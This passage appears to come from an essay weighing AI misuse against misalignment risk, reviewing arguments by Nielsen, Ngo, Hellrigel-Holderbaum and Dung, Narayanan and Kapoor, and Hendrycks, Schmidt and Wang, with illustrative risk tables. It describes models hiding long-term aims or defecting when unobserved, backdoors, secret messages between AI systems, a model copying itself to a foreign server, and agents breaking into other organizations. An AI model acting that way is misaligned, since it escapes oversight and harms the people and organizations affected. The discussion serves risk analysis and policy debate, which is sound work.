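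Steven Byrnes objects that if one ASI will dominate the world, alignment really is the goal, because that system's aims would settle everything. Nielsen answers that companies will pay for alignment anyway, so someone choosing where to work can do more good elsewhere. He adds that alignment work has probably hastened ASI while making a single dominant one less likely. His answer is persuasive for work that improves products, but less so for research into whether a model is hiding a long-term aim, since customers won't notice an aim that never shows in the product.

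Nielsen also concedes that the first ASI will probably be very expensive, so a rogue one wouldn't at first be a cheap recipe for ruin, though Bostrom's version of the hypothesis covers expensive technologies too. Nielsen expects cheap ASI to follow. Until it does, only a few companies and governments could lose control of one, and others can watch them, which makes the problem very different from terrorism.

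Another objection is that nobody in 5000 BCE would have expected humanity to survive a thousandfold increase in each person's destructive power, yet laws and institutions improved. Nielsen thinks it foolish to assume they will improve fast enough this time. His example of fire partly supports both sides. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, and by one estimate the United States spent $273 billion on protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion. A society can live with free attacks at that price when each fire does limited damage, but not if one fire might burn down every city.

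### Misaligned coalitions

Richard Ngo would go further and drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* he argues that once AI systems are agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something harmful, which it will then carry out by itself. After that first instruction, it will behave much like an agent that chose the harmful task on its own. He proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, and he thinks people usually won't need to know who is in charge within it.

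His case is strong where the technical work overlaps. Software that monitors what agents do can also monitor what users ask of them. Finding a model that behaves well until it detects a chance to defect is much the same problem as finding a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in training. Secret messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, because both are outside inputs that make a model misbehave.

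If a terrorist cell uses an AI agent to design a virus and order the materials, a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can reject a dangerous sequence without knowing whether a person or the agent placed the order. Clean indoor air also works equally well in both cases. These defenses don't require separating misuse from misalignment, but the police need to know whether people or the agent lead the cell. Arresting the members will probably end the plot if people lead it, but if the agent does, a copy on a hacked server could recruit replacements.

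The definition also requires that the coalition want power. Aum Shinrikyo might qualify, because its members expected to be among the few survivors of an apocalypse. A loner who wants everyone dead, himself included, does not qualify, even though he is the attacker whom easy destruction helps most.

The term "coalition" works less well inside an AI company. Suppose monitoring software finds that the newest model has copied itself to a server abroad. If the model acted alone, the engineers who run it are the right people to tell, and they will want to help. If one of those engineers ordered it, the report should go to management. If the chief executive did, the report should go to someone outside the company. The evidence could be identical in all three cases, and sending it to the wrong person might warn the culprit. A misaligned model may also have no human partners, only staff who help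 it without realizing, and "coalition" is an odd word for that.

Ngo proposes keeping one distinction, between small and large actors. A misaligned AI on a lone server in the Bahamas is a much smaller problem than one that serves a million customers or runs throughout a major military. People who fear small actors worry about AI spreading, while people who fear large actors worry about control of it becoming concentrated. The distinction resembles Shlegeris's division of misuse between weak and strong actors, but it also applies to rogue AI. An actor's size may be the more useful distinction when deciding who should have AI, but whether a human or an AI is giving the orders often matters more when stopping a plot that has already begun.

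### When fixing one risk feeds the other

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have a different reason for keeping misuse and misalignment apart. A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity, but preventing this by making AGI do what its owners want seems to create the risk of misuse. The owners may want to rule, and they could hardly build a dictatorship on a system that ignores instructions.

They don't think the trade-off is inevitable. In principle, it would disappear if an AGI served everyone whose interests count morally, since there would be nobody outside that group for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to carry out a long conspiracy. They distinguish static alignment, in which a system shares its owner's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which it keeps up as those goals change. A coup that takes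 years of planning would be hard without dynamic alignment.

Partial alignment could also combine the two dangers. A terrorist may only need a model obedient enough to answer one question about a pathogen, even if it is too unreliable to run a government and still has dangerous aims of its own. The trade-off between misuse and misalignment risk is therefore probably stronger for would-be dictators than for terrorists.

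In practice, they argue, several current techniques make misuse easier. Feedback training makes models more helpful and honest, including toward criminals. Harmlessness training counteracts this, but anyone who can fine-tune the model can cheaply undo it. Representation engineering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activations, can make a model more honest or more deceptive, depending on what its operator wants. Even corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system's goals, has this drawback, because whoever gains control can direct the system to carry out a massacre.

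Giving an AGI more autonomy can reduce the risk of misuse but increase the risk from misalignment. An AGI that firmly pursues its own goals, including a goal of resisting misuse, would be hard for a criminal to exploit, but it would also be the most dangerous kind if its goals were wrong. A passive system is less likely to seize power, but it can't refuse on principle to help a person seize power.

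If every attempt had the same chance of success, alignment research would reduce the total risk whenever it prevented more attempts by AIs than it added by humans. But the chances may differ. Suppose insiders with an obedient AGI would succeed half the time and an escaped system one time in ten. Each additional attempt by insiders would then cancel the benefit of preventing five attempts by escaped systems.

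Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and cover only a few techniques. They also find work that avoids the trade-off. Improving a model's robustness, so that its good behavior holds up against unfamiliar or hostile inputs, doesn't obviously help anyone misuse it. Slower races between developers, outside risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm and checks on customers' identities often reduce both risks, or at least don't reduce one by raising the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect these social measures to have more influence over misuse, because society can do little about a sufficiently powerful system that wants to disempower humanity once it is loose.

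### Defenses outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support defending against both risks at once, without merging them or agreeing that they are equally serious. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests will always be brittle, because harm depends on context that the model often lacks. For example, a criminal might ask it to summarize a stranger's public posts and then, separately, to write a friendly email. Both requests look innocent. The purpose is visible only in the criminal's own software, which combines the answers into an attack on the stranger's employer.

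They would therefore put the main defenses downstream of the model, where the attack arrives. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training stop fraudulent messages whoever writes them, and controls on materials and DNA orders stop bioweapons in the same way. They say the defenses needed against misuse "will also serve as protection against potential misalignment risks".

That supports a shared defense, but it comes from people who rank the risks very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger they discuss, meaning that the true risk might be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also expect companies to find bad behavior in minor tasks before trusting a system with major ones. The incidents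 of 2026 are some evidence against this, since several developers learned only afterwards that their agents had broken into other organizations.

A more serious problem is that downstream defenses are aimed at outsiders. A filter can catch a fraudulent email from a stranger, but it isn't designed to catch an AI system that the company has given a password and permission to move money. Narayanan and Kapoor propose giving every system the least access its task requires and keeping people in control of important decisions. These precautions are sound, and they apply to dishonest employees too. But they slow work down, so a company facing competition will be tempted to relax them.

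### What each measure changes

A measure can reduce the number of serious attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or both. The table compares the main candidates. Its entries are judgments about the usual direction of each effect, not its size.

| Measure | Risk from terrorists and criminals | Risk from states and powerful insiders | Risk from rogue AI | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
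| Biological defense | Lower | Lower for bioweapons, unchanged for coups | Lower | Success |
| Cyber defense | Lower | Lower | Lower | Success, and attempts by preventing theft of models |
| Refusal training | Lower until someone removes it | Little change | Little change | Attempts |
| Alignment research | May rise | May rise | Lower | Attempts |
| Limits on open-weight models | Lower for some months | May rise | Lower | Attempts, but may also weaken defenders |
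| Fewer developers | Lower | Higher | Lower if developers fail independently | Attempts |

Ranking the risks matters much more for some of these measures than for others. Suppose there are three serious attempts in all, each with a 10 percent chance of success.

| Change | Risk if people make two attempts and AI makes one | Risk if people make one attempt and AI makes two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 25.9% |
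| Halve the human attempts | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| Halve the AI attempts | 22.1% | 18.1% |
| Halve the chance of success | 13.9% | 13.9% |

Someone choosing between refusal training and alignment research needs to know which column of the table is closer to the truth, but someone improving defenses doesn't if people and AI systems would attack in the same way. If terrorists would use viruses and rogue AI would use hacking, cleaner air would lower only the risk from terrorists, and the ranking would matter again. The last row also leaves out cost. Halving an attack's chance of success might take hundreds of billions of dollars, while halving the number of human attempts might take a single rule about DNA orders.

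When the defenses depend on AI, alignment also belongs in the last row, because a dishonest system could weaken them. Defenses that people can check without AI avoid this problem.

### Who should have the technology

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, plan for rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI together. A state that builds a very powerful AI endangers every other state if it loses control of the AI or uses it to dominate. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage such a project, through cyberattacks or strikes on data centers. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter these projects, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. An advantage for attackers would reduce risk here, because it makes the threat of sabotage credible. But it would do little to protect citizens whose own government uses AI against them.

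They propose keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, protecting model parameters from theft and encouraging companies to block malicious use. They call training a model to refuse harmful requests the "tame" part of the problem, with clear criteria for success, while getting countries to cooperate is the hard part.

A simple rule that would fit this policy is to let a capability spread where defense has the advantage and restrict it where attack does. Suppose, as an invented example, that each organization with a powerful system adds 0.05 serious attempts by terrorists or rogue AI. Suppose too that a single holder would carry out an expected 0.2 successful seizures of absolute power, and that this figure falls in proportion as others acquire comparable systems.

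| Number of holders | Total risk if attempts succeed 10% of the time | Total risk if attempts succeed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 39.5% | 5.1% |

The safest number of holders is about 6 when attack is easy and about 20 when it is ten times harder. Better defenses therefore make it safer to spread power more widely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves warn that a state with a monopoly on the strongest AI could build an "unshakable totalitarian regime". *Alignment is not all you need* similarly argues that even if the world solved alignment and prevented ordinary misuse, whoever controlled the best systems would still control most of what the economy can produce.

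Ngo's argument that open-weight models help people defend themselves against states is relevant to the same choice, though it doesn't apply to terrorists. Concentration also has technical dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor recall the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s and warn that if most applications depend on one model, a single flaw exposes them all. They admit that promoting open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and would change their approach if AI developed in that direction. A critic writing in *AI is not normal technology* thinks their policies may be right for the opposite reason, because the more extraordinary AI is, the more important it is not to slow down defenders.

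The disagreement about restrictions is partly about chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare them to uranium, whose scarcity made it possible to limit nuclear weapons. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI has no such physical bottleneck. They expect restrictions to gain a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind closed ones. Both sides may be partly right. Training a leading model takes many advanced chips, so controls on them could limit the number of leading developers. Running a published model takes far fewer, so the same controls would do much less to limit its users.

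A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early restrictions can give defenders time and that AI may upset the balance in computer security for a while, as happened when teenagers brought down major websites in the internet's early years. They recommend using the time to protect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have weak defenses today. They also note that programs for finding software flaws automatically have been freely available for years, and that defenders benefited from them because they had better access to their own systems. This is less reassuring for biology, because a hospital can't fix its patients' vulnerabilities the way it can patch its software.

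The rule about spreading only what favors defense is also hard to apply because developers release whole models, and a single model may be good at both hacking and biology. Removing the biology skills before release would help, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that stripping out dual-use skills also takes them away from defenders, while determined attackers can train their own tools. That objection is strong for computer security, where defenders need the same skills as attackers, but weaker for pathogens, because the people who install air filters and screen DNA orders don't need a public model that can design a virus.
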